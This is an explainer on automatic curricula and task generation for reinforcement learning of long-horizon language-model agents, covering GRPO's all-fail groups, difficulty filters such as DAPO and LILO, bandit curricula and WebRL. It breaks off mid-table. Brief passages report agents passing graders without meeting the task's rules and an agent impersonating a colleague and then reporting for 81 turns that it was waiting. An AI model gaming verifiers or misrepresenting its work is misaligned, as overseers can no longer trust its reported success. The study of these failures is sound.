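# Automatic curricula and self-generated tasks for long-horizon agent reinforcement learning

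## Why does reward run out on long agent tasks?

An automatic curriculum is a rule or a model that uses a learning agent's own results to choose its training tasks or their order. The agents here are language models that issue a command, a search or a message, read the result, and act again until the task is over. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent on its own attempts. The agent tries a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the actions from the better attempts more probable. This works only if some attempts score better than others. On tasks with many steps, the attempts often all fail alike, and automatic curricula are one of several ways to address that problem.

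### One task and its reward

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks that later work on agents has extended. In one task, a customer played by a second language model wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The agent has to find the order, look up the cheaper versions, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell the customer both amounts, and file the return with the refund going to the right credit card.

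The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from, which here means the shop's database, the fifteen functions that read or change it, and the simulated customer. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the customer's first message to the end of the conversation. A task's horizon is the number of steps it needs or allows. When the rollout ends, a verifier, the program that decides whether it succeeded, compares the database with the single correct end state and looks for the two amounts in the agent's messages. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. A reward that comes only at the end is called a terminal reward. Here it gives no credit for partial progress, so an agent that did everything above but refunded the wrong card gets the same 0 as an agent that never found the order.

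*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) includes banking tasks that take 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33, with the bank's rules spread over 698 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it.

### How GRPO scores a group of rollouts

The usual algorithm for training agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The agent makes a group of G rollouts of the same task, and GRPO scores each one against the rest:

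advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Training raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive, lowers it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if zero.

If two rollouts in a group of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and the seven failures get about −0.38 each, so GRPO weights a rare success heavily. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0 in these two cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) These groups are called all-pass and all-fail, and they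 provide no contrast between success and failure, unlike mixed groups, which contain both.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that the learning signal from an all-fail group is exactly zero, even in finer versions of the algorithm that compare single steps different rollouts took from the same situation. Each step receives a discounted share of the final reward, so when every rollout's reward is zero, every step's share is zero too. Where the reward includes partial credit or penalties, failed rollouts can still differ a little, but *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the signal from such differences as much weaker.

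When every rollout in a group fails, subtracting the group mean gives each one an advantage of zero. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with a fixed reference, so each rollout in an all-fail group gets −1 and the update pushes the model away from all of them. On average, this raises the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds. But the size of the push is proportional to the gradient of the success rate, which shrinks towards zero as successes become rarer. The method therefore helps less on long tasks, where almost every attempt fails and a group of eight failures does little to narrow the search.

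### What length does to the success rate

The success rate p is the probability that the current agent completes a given task in one rollout. If a task needs every step to go right, and each step succeeds independently with probability 0.9, then p is 0.9^10, or about 35%, for a ten-step task and 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, for a fifty-step task.

The chance of a mixed group follows directly. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and every other group is mixed, which leaves 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight:

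| Steps in the task | Success rate | All-fail groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 3.2% | 96.7% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 70.7% | 29.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.98% | 0.02% |

On a fifty-step task, the agent needs about 200 rollouts, or 25 groups of eight, before it can expect a first success. The wait is much longer when each step is less reliable. Yang and colleagues calculate it for a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward, the other leaves it in place, and the agent reaches the end only if it moves forward at every step. If the agent picks the forward action half the time and the chain has twenty links, the expected wait is over 130,000 groups of eight.

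*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic can also help the agent, because once steps are fairly reliable, a small gain in step accuracy greatly increases the length of task it can complete. Increasing step accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the success rate on the fifty-step task from 0.5% to about 60%. This is the main reason to expect easier training tasks to help. If practice on ten-step tasks makes each step more reliable, and the long task consists of similar steps, the agent may become capable of the long task before it has completed it even once.

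Measured shares of wasted groups are large, though lower than those in the bottom rows of the table. *Where to Start, How to Move* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on function-calling tasks, using groups of sixteen attempts. All sixteen attempts failed in 43% of groups at the first measurement and in 23% at the end. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) puts the success rate of untrained open models on its long computing tasks at roughly 10% or lower. It calculates that 66% of groups of eight would be all-fail at a 5% success rate, and 92% at a 1% success rate.

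The contrast within a group also disappears when every attempt succeeds. Wang, Lu and colleagues first trained a model on worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on airline service tasks. Every attempt passed in 45% of the GRPO groups, while every attempt failed in only 12%.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

Treating steps as independent is a simplification, because agents can notice and repair mistakes, and one mistake can cause others. The closest thing to a test of this assumption is data on how success falls as tasks take humans longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work, however far it has come. This is the independence assumption with minutes in place of steps. Ord dropped the proposal in 2026, after fitting curves in which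 the hazard falls as the task goes on.

Even the falling hazard may be an artefact. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data pooled over many tasks cannot show whether the hazard falls within a single task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, each with its own constant hazard. Attempts at the hard tasks mostly fail early, so the attempts still running are mostly on easy tasks, and the pooled hazard falls although no single task's hazard does. Step-level records suggest that agents instead get worse during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error.

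*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison by testing 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of twenty. The chains succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the product of the subtask rates predicts. Part of that gap probably comes from the grading, which checks only the end of the chain and the earlier results that something later depends on. Efficient runs also finished the twenty nominal subtasks in a median of fourteen calls, so they were not completing twenty separate tasks. Still, the pass rate fell from 93% on single subtasks to 61% on the full chains. The table above is best read as showing the trend, since a real agent's success rate at fifty steps may be higher or lower than 0.5%.

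### Four shortages under one name

Papers on agent training often say "sparse reward" for four different shortages, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The arithmetic describes a lack of successful rollouts. The agent never reaches the reward, so the update has nothing to reinforce.

An agent that sometimes succeeds has a different problem, credit assignment, because the reward doesn't show which steps mattered. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between groups where every rollout fails, which teach the agent nothing at any step, and successes, which give one number that the algorithm has to spread over the whole rollout. GRPO spreads it evenly, so a mistake that the agent later repaired gets the same credit as the repair. Hu and colleagues add that in a group of eight with one success, the seven failed rollouts all get the same penalty, whether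 they nearly finished or made no progress. *T1* (2026) gives this as one reason for training a terminal agent with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network learns to predict reward, giving a separate estimate for each point in the rollout.

The consequences of a mistake can appear long after the mistake itself. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In one run from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If GRPO penalised that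 rollout, it would give every turn of waiting the same advantage as the mistaken renaming.

There are also too few long tasks to train on. The tasks in large training collections are short. On SWE-Smith, a collection of about 50,000 software repairs, Hu and colleagues measured a median of two minutes per rollout for a strong model. Long tasks exist mainly in benchmarks of tens to a few hundred items, each of which took experts weeks to make and is used only for testing. Shi and colleagues' banking set has 97 tasks, and Yao and colleagues' original airline set has 50.

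Long agent tasks may also lack a reliable verifier. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may not mean the agent succeeded, since it can file a return without the confirmation that the shop's rules require and still pass. When Wan and colleagues had a reviewer attack their finished grader, the reviewer found six ways to make it accept wrong work or reject correct work. A faulty task can also be mistaken for a hard one. All 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested failed 18 of the 226 chain tasks on every attempt. A reference solution passes the grader on each of the 18, but it is unclear whether the tasks are hard or their instructions omit something the grader checks. Every attempt fails in either case, so a curriculum that responds to failure will respond to faulty tasks as well as hard ones.

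Training on tasks the agent sometimes completes can address the lack of successes, and generating new ones can address the lack of tasks. Shorter tasks also help somewhat with credit assignment, because fewer steps share the single reward. But each new task needs its own verifier, so generating tasks makes the shortage of verifiers more pressing.

Other remedies leave the tasks unchanged. Hu and colleagues build each task from a hidden, complete solution and reward the agent for how much of it the workspace already matches, so failed rollouts get different scores. Yang and colleagues reward steps that lead to something the agent has not yet seen in that rollout, but only in groups where every rollout fails. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) also lists methods that use known answers to correct failed attempts, and methods that bring in outside guidance. Some techniques for step-level credit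 don't help when every rollout fails, because they value a step by how often rollouts that continue from it succeed, and so give every step a value of zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) saw this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* on a search problem that their model never solved.

### Three ways to change the training tasks

Automatic curricula differ in what they can change. For example, suppose the agent fails the water-bottle order every time.

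Task-selection methods choose which tasks from an existing pool the agent attempts next, or which groups of attempts count in the update. *DAPO* (2025), for instance, discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. Such a method can set the water-bottle order aside and return to it later. But selection cannot help if no task in the pool is both useful and within the agent's reach, as Wang, Lu and colleagues point out.

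A method that generates tasks can write a new task in which, for example, a customer only wants to return a bottle. But it must also produce a consistent database, instructions for the simulated customer and a correct end state. An error in any of these makes the task impossible or its reward wrong.

The remaining option is to keep the same task but start the agent partway through it. Kim and colleagues replay the opening steps of a successful rollout and then let the agent take over. In the shop, the agent might start with the order open and the prices already looked up, so that it only has to tell the customer the amounts and file the return. As the agent improves, it takes over earlier in the task. This start-state curriculum needs a successful rollout to replay, which must come from another source if the agent has none.

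All three could make hard, long tasks learnable, or they could only change which tasks the agent learns. Results on the training tasks can't settle this. The curriculum picks those tasks, so the agent's success rate can rise simply because they got easier, and a larger share of mixed groups shows only that the agent had something to learn from. Stronger evidence would be more success on target tasks that the researchers fixed in advance, from the normal start and without help, preferably for the same number of training rollouts. Several experiments meet at least the first part of this standard. Wang, Lu and colleagues never generate tasks from their test tasks, Kim and colleagues test every agent from the original starting point, and Prakash and Buvanesh choose a single hard problem at the outset and check whether the agent ever learns to solve it.

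More success can mean that the agent more reliably completes tasks it already completed occasionally, or that it completes a never-solved task, one on which all attempts so far have failed. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, helps distinguish these cases. In *DeepSeekMath*, training with GRPO improved the model's most frequent answer but did not change pass@k. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to the model becoming more consistent rather than more capable. However, the model could often solve those mathematics problems before training. On a long agent task with a success rate near zero, consistency is of little use until the agent first succeeds.

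## Which tasks give a learning signal, and what does filtering by difficulty do?

The simplest automatic curricula select tasks from a fixed pool. They estimate the agent's success rate on each task or type of task and concentrate training where that rate is not close to 0 or 1. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from mathematics and logic puzzles, where an attempt is one written answer rather than a series of actions.

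### The variance of a pass-or-fail reward

Let the reward r be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is p. Because r is always 0 or 1, r² equals r, and the mean of r² is p as well. The variance is therefore

mean of r² − (mean of r)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets p as how often the model produces a correct attempt to learn from, and 1 − p as how much room it has left to improve.

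Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, call p(1 − p) the learnability of a task and relate it to how much a small update can raise the expected reward. That gain is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If the algorithm subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, the squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model. The proof assumes that the rewards and the gradients are uncorrelated in a certain sense, and it gives only an upper bound, so the model may still learn little from a task at p = 0.5.

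GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, and Foster and colleagues point out that this cancels the dependence on p. The average squared advantage is then the same for a task at p = 0.1 as for one at p = 0.5. There is still a milder preference for middling tasks, because the average absolute advantage and the chance of getting a mixed group are both highest at p = 0.5. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate the average absolute advantage as 2√(p(1 − p)) in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*.

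| Success rate | p(1 − p), as a share of its peak | Average size of GRPO advantage | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.00 | 99.2% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 0.92 | 94.2% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.60 | 57.0% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.44 | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.20 | 7.7% |

These measures are symmetric around a rate of 0.5, so their values at 0.9 are the same as at 0.1. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the choice of task hardly matters on any of them.

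Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, base their argument on how far training on a task could move the model. Their training objective penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with strength β, so each task has a best reachable model. They state that the KL divergence between the starting model and this one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the starting model's success rate on the task. This inequality does not hold in general. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, their own formula gives a divergence of 0.120, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.125. When the penalty is weak, the divergence is close to (1 − p)/β, which is largest for tasks the model rarely solves. The model may therefore have the most to learn in total from hard tasks, even though it learns little from a typical group of attempts at them.

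### From learning progress to success rates

The idea of choosing tasks by how much the learner gains from them is older than its use with language models. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used a multi-armed bandit to choose what a network trained on next. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards, balancing options that have given high rewards against options it has rarely tried. The reward was learning progress, measured by how fast the network's prediction accuracy or its complexity increased. The bandit had to keep revising its estimates because a task stops producing progress once the network has learned it.

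*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) used prediction error instead of progress to choose levels of a simulated environment. After each attempt at a level, it scored the level by the average size of the advantage estimates, which measure how far the outcome differed from the agent's value network's prediction. It then returned more often to levels with high scores. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that this method only chooses among levels the agent has already met and does not create new ones.

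*Ladders of Thought* (2026) still uses learning progress. It sorts questions into buckets by the number of reasoning steps and rewards a bandit when accuracy on validation questions rises. But GRPO already makes several attempts at every task, which gives a rough success rate without extra sampling, and most recent methods start from that rate.

### Discarding groups after the attempts

Dynamic sampling in *DAPO* discards all-pass and all-fail groups and refills the batch. It can discard groups only after the rollouts are complete, so the model makes 16 attempts at each of 512 problems first.

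If a share m of groups is mixed, filling a batch with only mixed groups takes 1/m times as many rollouts. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained on banking tasks without generating new ones, 57.7% of groups were mixed, which implies about 1.7 times as many rollouts. In the earlier fifty-step example, 4% of groups are mixed, so filling a batch takes 25 times as many.

*DAPO* adds dynamic sampling as the last of five changes to GRPO. Dynamic sampling produced the largest single gain of the five, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *DAPO* also reports that training took no longer overall. Much of the generation time is spent waiting for the few longest answers, so extra attempts add proportionally less time, and the model needed fewer updates to reach the same score. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), however, describes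 repeatedly regenerating batches as adding substantial time.

Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), an agent benchmark where a model has to call the right functions over several turns of a conversation. Both methods had the same budget of generated rollouts, including the ones DAPO discarded. The figures are average success rates over three attempts per task.

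| Model size | Before training | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16.3% | 22.3% | 19.7% |
| 4B | 23.7% | 54.3% | 42.0% |
| 8B | 38.0% | 52.0% | 58.7% |

DAPO scored lower than GRPO at the two smaller model sizes, by 12.3 points at 4B, but 6.7 points higher at 8B. Kim and colleagues also tested the models on three kinds of task absent from training, such as conversations with a missing function or parameter. On these tasks, DAPO's advantage at 8B disappeared (45.4% for DAPO and 45.7% for GRPO), and it still scored lower at 4B (32.5% and 40.3%).

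The same model that just failed generates the groups that refill a batch, so the new groups can all fail too. With a fixed budget, using rollouts for refills also leaves fewer for later updates. The comparison does not measure how much results vary between training runs, so part of the pattern may be chance. Still, it does not support the claim that filling a batch with mixed groups reliably produces a better agent for the same number of rollouts.

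### Narrower filters

DAPO treats a problem that the model solved once in 16 attempts the same as one it solved eight times. LILO, a method from Foster and colleagues, instead ranks problems by p(1 − p), where p is the model's observed success rate over eight attempts. It draws a candidate pool four times the size of the batch and trains on the top-ranked quarter.

If training itself uses eight attempts per question, LILO can reuse the attempts it has already made, but it still needs about four times as many rollouts per update. Foster and colleagues reply that sampling took much less time than the updates. In one of their set-ups, an update took 200 seconds and sampling took 20, so quadrupling the sampling lengthened each iteration from 220 to 280 seconds. Sampling would take a larger share of each iteration for agents whose rollouts involve dozens of tool calls.

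LILO improved final test accuracy in all five main comparisons, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. With GRPO, it raised accuracy from 35.5% to 37.1% and matched the baseline's best score in about two-thirds as many updates. But LILO used four times as many rollouts per update, so it needed about 2.7 times as many rollouts to reach that score. The stronger argument for LILO is that several of its runs levelled off at a higher accuracy, which the baseline might not have reached even with more rollouts.

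Foster and colleagues report limits to LILO. On a set of easier school problems, learnable questions became scarce as training accuracy approached 95%, and they had to double the candidate pool. Test accuracy on the same set stayed below 60%, and LILO did not narrow that gap. A model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning barely improved, although LILO still found it plenty of questions with high scores. A question can also score highly because success depends on luck rather than skill. A model asked for the result of a coin flip is right half the time, which gives the question the highest possible score. An agent task could have the same defect if its simulated customer mentions a necessary detail in only half the conversations.

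Bae and colleagues select problems by success rate thresholds instead of ranking them. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the problem enters the batch if its success rate falls between a lower and an upper threshold. Sampling continues until the batch holds 16 problems. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different thresholds and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

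| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Drop only all-fail groups | 24.9 |
| Drop only all-pass groups | 24.2 |
| Success rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

The filter that matches DAPO's raised the score by one point, and tightening it added almost three more. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 39.6 without a filter, 39.9 with the DAPO-like filter, and 41.8 when the filter kept only problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7. Bae and colleagues attribute the poor results of one-sided filters to an imbalance between reinforcing good attempts and penalising bad ones. Small differences in the table deserve caution because a single problem on one of the five benchmarks changes that benchmark's score by about 3.3 points and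 the average by about 0.7.

The effect of filtering depends on when it happens as well as on the range of success rates kept. Bae and colleagues first filtered the problems once before training, using the starting model's success rates and thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, and the trained model scored 26.3, no better than with plain GRPO. When they filtered during training with the same thresholds, the model scored 29.8.

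Narrow limits require more rollouts partly because 16 attempts give a poor estimate of a problem's success rate. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the filter keeps only problems with seven, eight or nine successes, so it discards a problem whose true rate is exactly 0.5 45% of the time. In Bae and colleagues' runs, this setting overtook plain GRPO in less than half the updates, but filling the batches could take so many rollouts that training lasted longer overall.

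Other methods try to save compute by predicting which tasks will be informative before the model attempts them. For example, WebRL, a training system for web agents, uses a learned critic to screen newly written tasks.

### A bandit over categories

Chen and colleagues estimate the value of whole categories, such as difficulty levels, and get the estimate from rollouts that training needs anyway. Every category has a score, which starts at zero. For each place in the batch, the method picks a category at random, with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ), and then picks any problem within it. A low temperature τ concentrates training on the categories with the highest scores. The model attempts the problems and learns from them as usual. The average size of the advantages in each category then serves as that category's payoff, and its score becomes

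new score = α × payoff + (1 − α) × old score

where α sets how quickly old results fade. The method makes no extra rollouts and discards none. In exchange, it knows nothing about individual problems, and an unsolvable problem in a productive category will keep using up attempts. It also needs someone to define the categories beforehand.

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues trained the model on the three easiest levels of each of three kinds of puzzle, then tested it on a harder fourth level.

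| Puzzle, hardest level | 3B, random order | 3B, bandit | 7B, random order | 7B, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra (deduction) | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D (finding a rule) | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |

The smaller model gained six to seven points on each puzzle, while the larger one gained on one puzzle and lost slightly on two. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the harder problems and needs a curriculum less. A fixed order from easy to hard often did worse than random order. With the fixed order, the smaller model scored only 32.1% on Countdown, probably because it spent too long on problems it had already learned.

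### Variants of nearly mastered problems

A method that writes new problems from old ones also has to choose how difficult its seed problems should be. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Question Begets Question* that problems the model usually solves made better seeds than harder ones. They studied competition mathematics, not agents, so each problem had a single integer answer and needed no environment.

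In each of the method's 20 rounds, a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, writes variants of the seed problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model trains with GRPO on 300 of them. The training problems that the updated model solves in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts become the seeds for the next round. Bao and colleagues tested the trained model on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, on which the original model scored 5.6%.

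| Seeds for the variants | Test score after training |
|---|---|
| Solved 8 to 15 times in 16 | 16.46% |
| Solved 1 to 7 times in 16 | 11.35% |
| Solved 1 to 15 times in 16 | 11.91% |

Harder seeds did better at first, taking the model to 14.17% halfway through training, but it then lost the gain. GRPO on the original competition problems alone reached 11.53% with a sixth of the updates. The order of the problems also mattered. When Bao and colleagues shuffled the 6,000 problems from the best run and trained on them in one pass, the model scored 14.44%.

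This result is compatible with the preference for p = 0.5 because it concerns the seed problems, and the variants used for training can be harder or easier than their seeds. After the model attempts the new variants, the method favours those it solved closest to eight times in 16, so the training problems are of middling difficulty. Bao and colleagues say harder seeds do worse because the model more often fails every attempt at their variants. That can be only part of the reason, because the method excludes never-solved variants from training unless it runs short of others. The repeated scores come from testing the same trained model several times, not from repeating the training.

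### What happens to never-solved tasks

Filtering by difficulty cannot create a learning signal that the task pool lacks. Wang, Lu and colleagues used dynamic sampling in their GRPO baseline, and 22.2% of its groups on the banking tasks still failed on every attempt. Dynamic sampling kept those groups out of the update, but only after the agent had run the rollouts. Over the same run, the share of groups that passed on every attempt grew from 18.0% in the first half to 22.3% in the second, so more groups also gave no signal because the agent always succeeded.

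Every score in this section is zero for a task the agent never solves (p = 0). In the analysis by Bae and colleagues, a model that never solves a problem counts as already optimal on it, because the best reachable model only changes the probabilities of answers that the current model can already produce. A long target task that the agent cannot yet complete therefore drops out of training, even though it may be the reason for the training.

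Removing an all-fail group from a GRPO batch loses no useful information at that step, and it protects training from tasks that are impossible because of a faulty verifier. In most of these methods, the exclusion is also temporary. DAPO and LILO draw from the whole pool again at every step. Bae and colleagues put the least-visited problems first, so a rejected problem returns after the others have been tried. Chen and colleagues' bandit never reduces a category's probability to zero.

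This is a good defence of DAPO's filter but a weaker one of narrow filters, which also discard rare successes. With success-rate limits of 0.3 and 0.7, a filter discards problems that the model solved one to four times in 16, along with those it never solved. On a hard agent task, the first successes will usually fall in that range, and GRPO would weight them most heavily. The mathematics pools had enough problems of medium difficulty to make up for the loss, but a small pool of long tasks may not.

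*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes even DAPO's version because it gives every problem the same number of attempts. Hard problems are then nearly always discarded, and training shifts towards problems of medium difficulty. The paper proposes giving hard problems more attempts. At a success rate of 1%, going from eight attempts to 64 raises the chance of getting both successes and failures from 8% to 47%, but extra attempts don't help if the success rate is zero.

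A never-solved task can then return only if training on other tasks raises its success rate. There is some evidence of this in mathematics and puzzles. The problems that passed Bae and colleagues' filter were steadily harder for the starting model as training went on, so the model being trained was beginning to solve problems that had been too hard for it. Chen and colleagues' smaller model improved on a level it had never practised.

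Bao and colleagues tested the point most directly, on 499 competition problems that never served as seeds and that their model had failed in all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solved them 5.3% of the time. Some of that rise would have appeared without learning, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. An earlier stage of training had also included worked solutions to most of these problems. Bao and colleagues don't report a success rate on the same problems after ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the curriculum.

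## How are a web agent's failures turned into new tasks?

Difficulty filters set a failed task aside until practice on other tasks makes the agent able to solve it. In failure-driven task synthesis, a language model writes new tasks using the failed one as an example. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) applied this idea to web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. Later researchers have used WebRL as a baseline for their own agents.

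The agents work in WebArena, a test environment with its own copies of a forum, the code-hosting site GitLab, a map, an online shop and the shop's management pages. At each step, the agent receives the instruction, its past actions and the simplified HTML of the current page. It responds with one action, such as clicking a link, typing into a box or ending the task with an answer. A correct solution takes about ten steps on average, and the only reward comes at the end.

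Qi and colleagues tested on WebArena-Lite, which contains 165 human-checked tasks from WebArena's 812. It also comes with 1,186 training examples, each with an instruction, a demonstration and a grading rule, but they considered these far too few to train a strong agent.

### One phase of WebRL

The model first learns to imitate the demonstrations. It then attempts the training instructions, and the ones it fails form the first failure set. Eight phases of reinforcement learning follow, each with 500 new instructions.

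At the start of a phase, GPT-4o receives examples of instructions the agent failed to carry out and writes new ones for the same website. Its prompt calls for tasks that are more varied but about as difficult, and that reuse the names of places, users and products from the examples, since a shopping site may not stock an invented product.

A critic then scores each new instruction. The critic is a network trained on past rollouts to predict whether the agent will succeed, given the instruction and the current page. Its score on the starting page, before the agent acts, estimates the success rate p. This estimate takes one pass through the network, whereas LILO needs eight rollouts to estimate a problem's success rate. WebRL keeps instructions with scores between 0.05 and 0.75, a range that lets in harder tasks than a filter centred on 0.5 would.

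The critic's scores are useful only if they are accurate for untried tasks, and Qi and colleagues do not report how well the scores match actual success rates. In the first phase they can hardly match at all because, according to the published algorithm, the critic's output layer starts with random weights and is not trained until the end of that phase.

GPT-4o can also write tasks that the websites do not support. Qi and colleagues reviewed generated tasks by hand to find such cases, then used what they learned to write a prompt with feasibility rules for each site. GPT-4o uses this prompt to reject impossible tasks.

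The agent attempts the remaining 500 instructions. These have no grading rules, so a second trained model labels each rollout as a success or failure, with about 80% accuracy. The agent and the critic train on these rollouts and some older successes. WebRL stores the new successes for later phases and adds the failed instructions to the failure set, which provides GPT-4o's next examples. WebRL treats all failures alike, whereas SENTINEL distinguishes partly solved tasks from never-solved ones.

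Qi and colleagues give an example from the shop's management pages. The agent failed a task that asked for the order quantity from a report on best-selling products for October 2022, "for the year". In the next phase, GPT-4o wrote a similar task for January 2022 that asked for the report "with a yearly interval". The new wording made it clearer what kind of report to request, and the agent succeeded. Qi and colleagues say that this success then helped the agent with the original wording. Other new tasks, such as comparing the largest pending orders with the largest completed ones, are harder than earlier ones.

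The report task became easier because its wording became clearer, while the work itself hardly changed. It is therefore a weak example of a stepping-stone task, which should teach a skill that the target task needs. Qi and colleagues also selected this single case themselves, and they note that the tasks they show from one phase do not necessarily descend from those shown from the previous phase. They do not report how many of the failed instructions the final agent can complete.

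### How WebRL limits forgetting

Training on new tasks in every phase can make the agent forget what it learned from the old ones. WebRL counters this by limiting how far the model can change in one phase and by replaying past successes.

To limit change, training compares the current model π with the model from the end of the previous phase, π_ref. For each action a in situation s, it minimises the squared difference between the two sides of

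β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = A(s, a)

where A is the advantage, the estimate of how much better the action was than expected. The constant β sets the strength of the limit. If an action has an advantage of 0.5 and β is 1, the target is e^0.5, or about 1.6 times the action's previous probability. If β is 0.1, the target is e^5, or about 148 times, which for most actions is no limit at all. An action with a negative advantage gets a target below its previous probability.

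WebRL does not calculate the advantage from a group of rollouts, as GRPO does. It uses the critic's estimates of the chance of success before and after the action, V(now) and V(next). Leaving out discounting, the advantage of any action before the last is

A = ½ [V(next) − V(now)] + ½ [final reward − V(now)]

If an action raises the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, its advantage is 0.4 when the rollout succeeds and −0.1 when it fails. A single failed rollout can therefore teach the agent something, as long as the critic gave it some chance of success. If the critic correctly predicts zero throughout a task the agent has never solved, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns as little as it would from a GRPO group in which every rollout fails.

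For replay, WebRL stores only successful rollouts, because a correct action in a failed rollout would usually get a negative advantage. From these, it selects actions whose perplexity under the current model is between 1/0.95 and 1/0.5. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to an action's tokens, so the selected actions have a mean token probability between 0.5 and 0.95. The model already knows actions with higher probabilities well, and those with lower probabilities are still unfamiliar. This filter applies the preference for medium difficulty to single actions. Qi and colleagues tested the filter over one phase of training.

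| Past actions replayed | Success rate after one phase |
|---|---|
| All | 29.1% |
| Average probability above 0.95 | 27.9% |
| Average probability between 0.5 and 0.95 | 31.5% |
| Average probability below 0.5 | 23.0% |

The best and second-best settings differ by four test tasks, so the evidence that unfamiliar actions are harmful is stronger than the evidence that the upper cut-off helps.

The curriculum depends on these protections. When Qi and colleagues removed the replay, the agent got worse as the phases went on. When they also removed the limit on change, it performed worse than the imitation-trained model it had started from, even though it still received new tasks in every phase.

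### Results on WebArena-Lite

The main baseline is DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method for agents that control devices. It also alternates between rollouts and training, but its tasks stay the same.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Imitation | 20.6% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| DigiRL | 30.3% | 31.5% | not tested |
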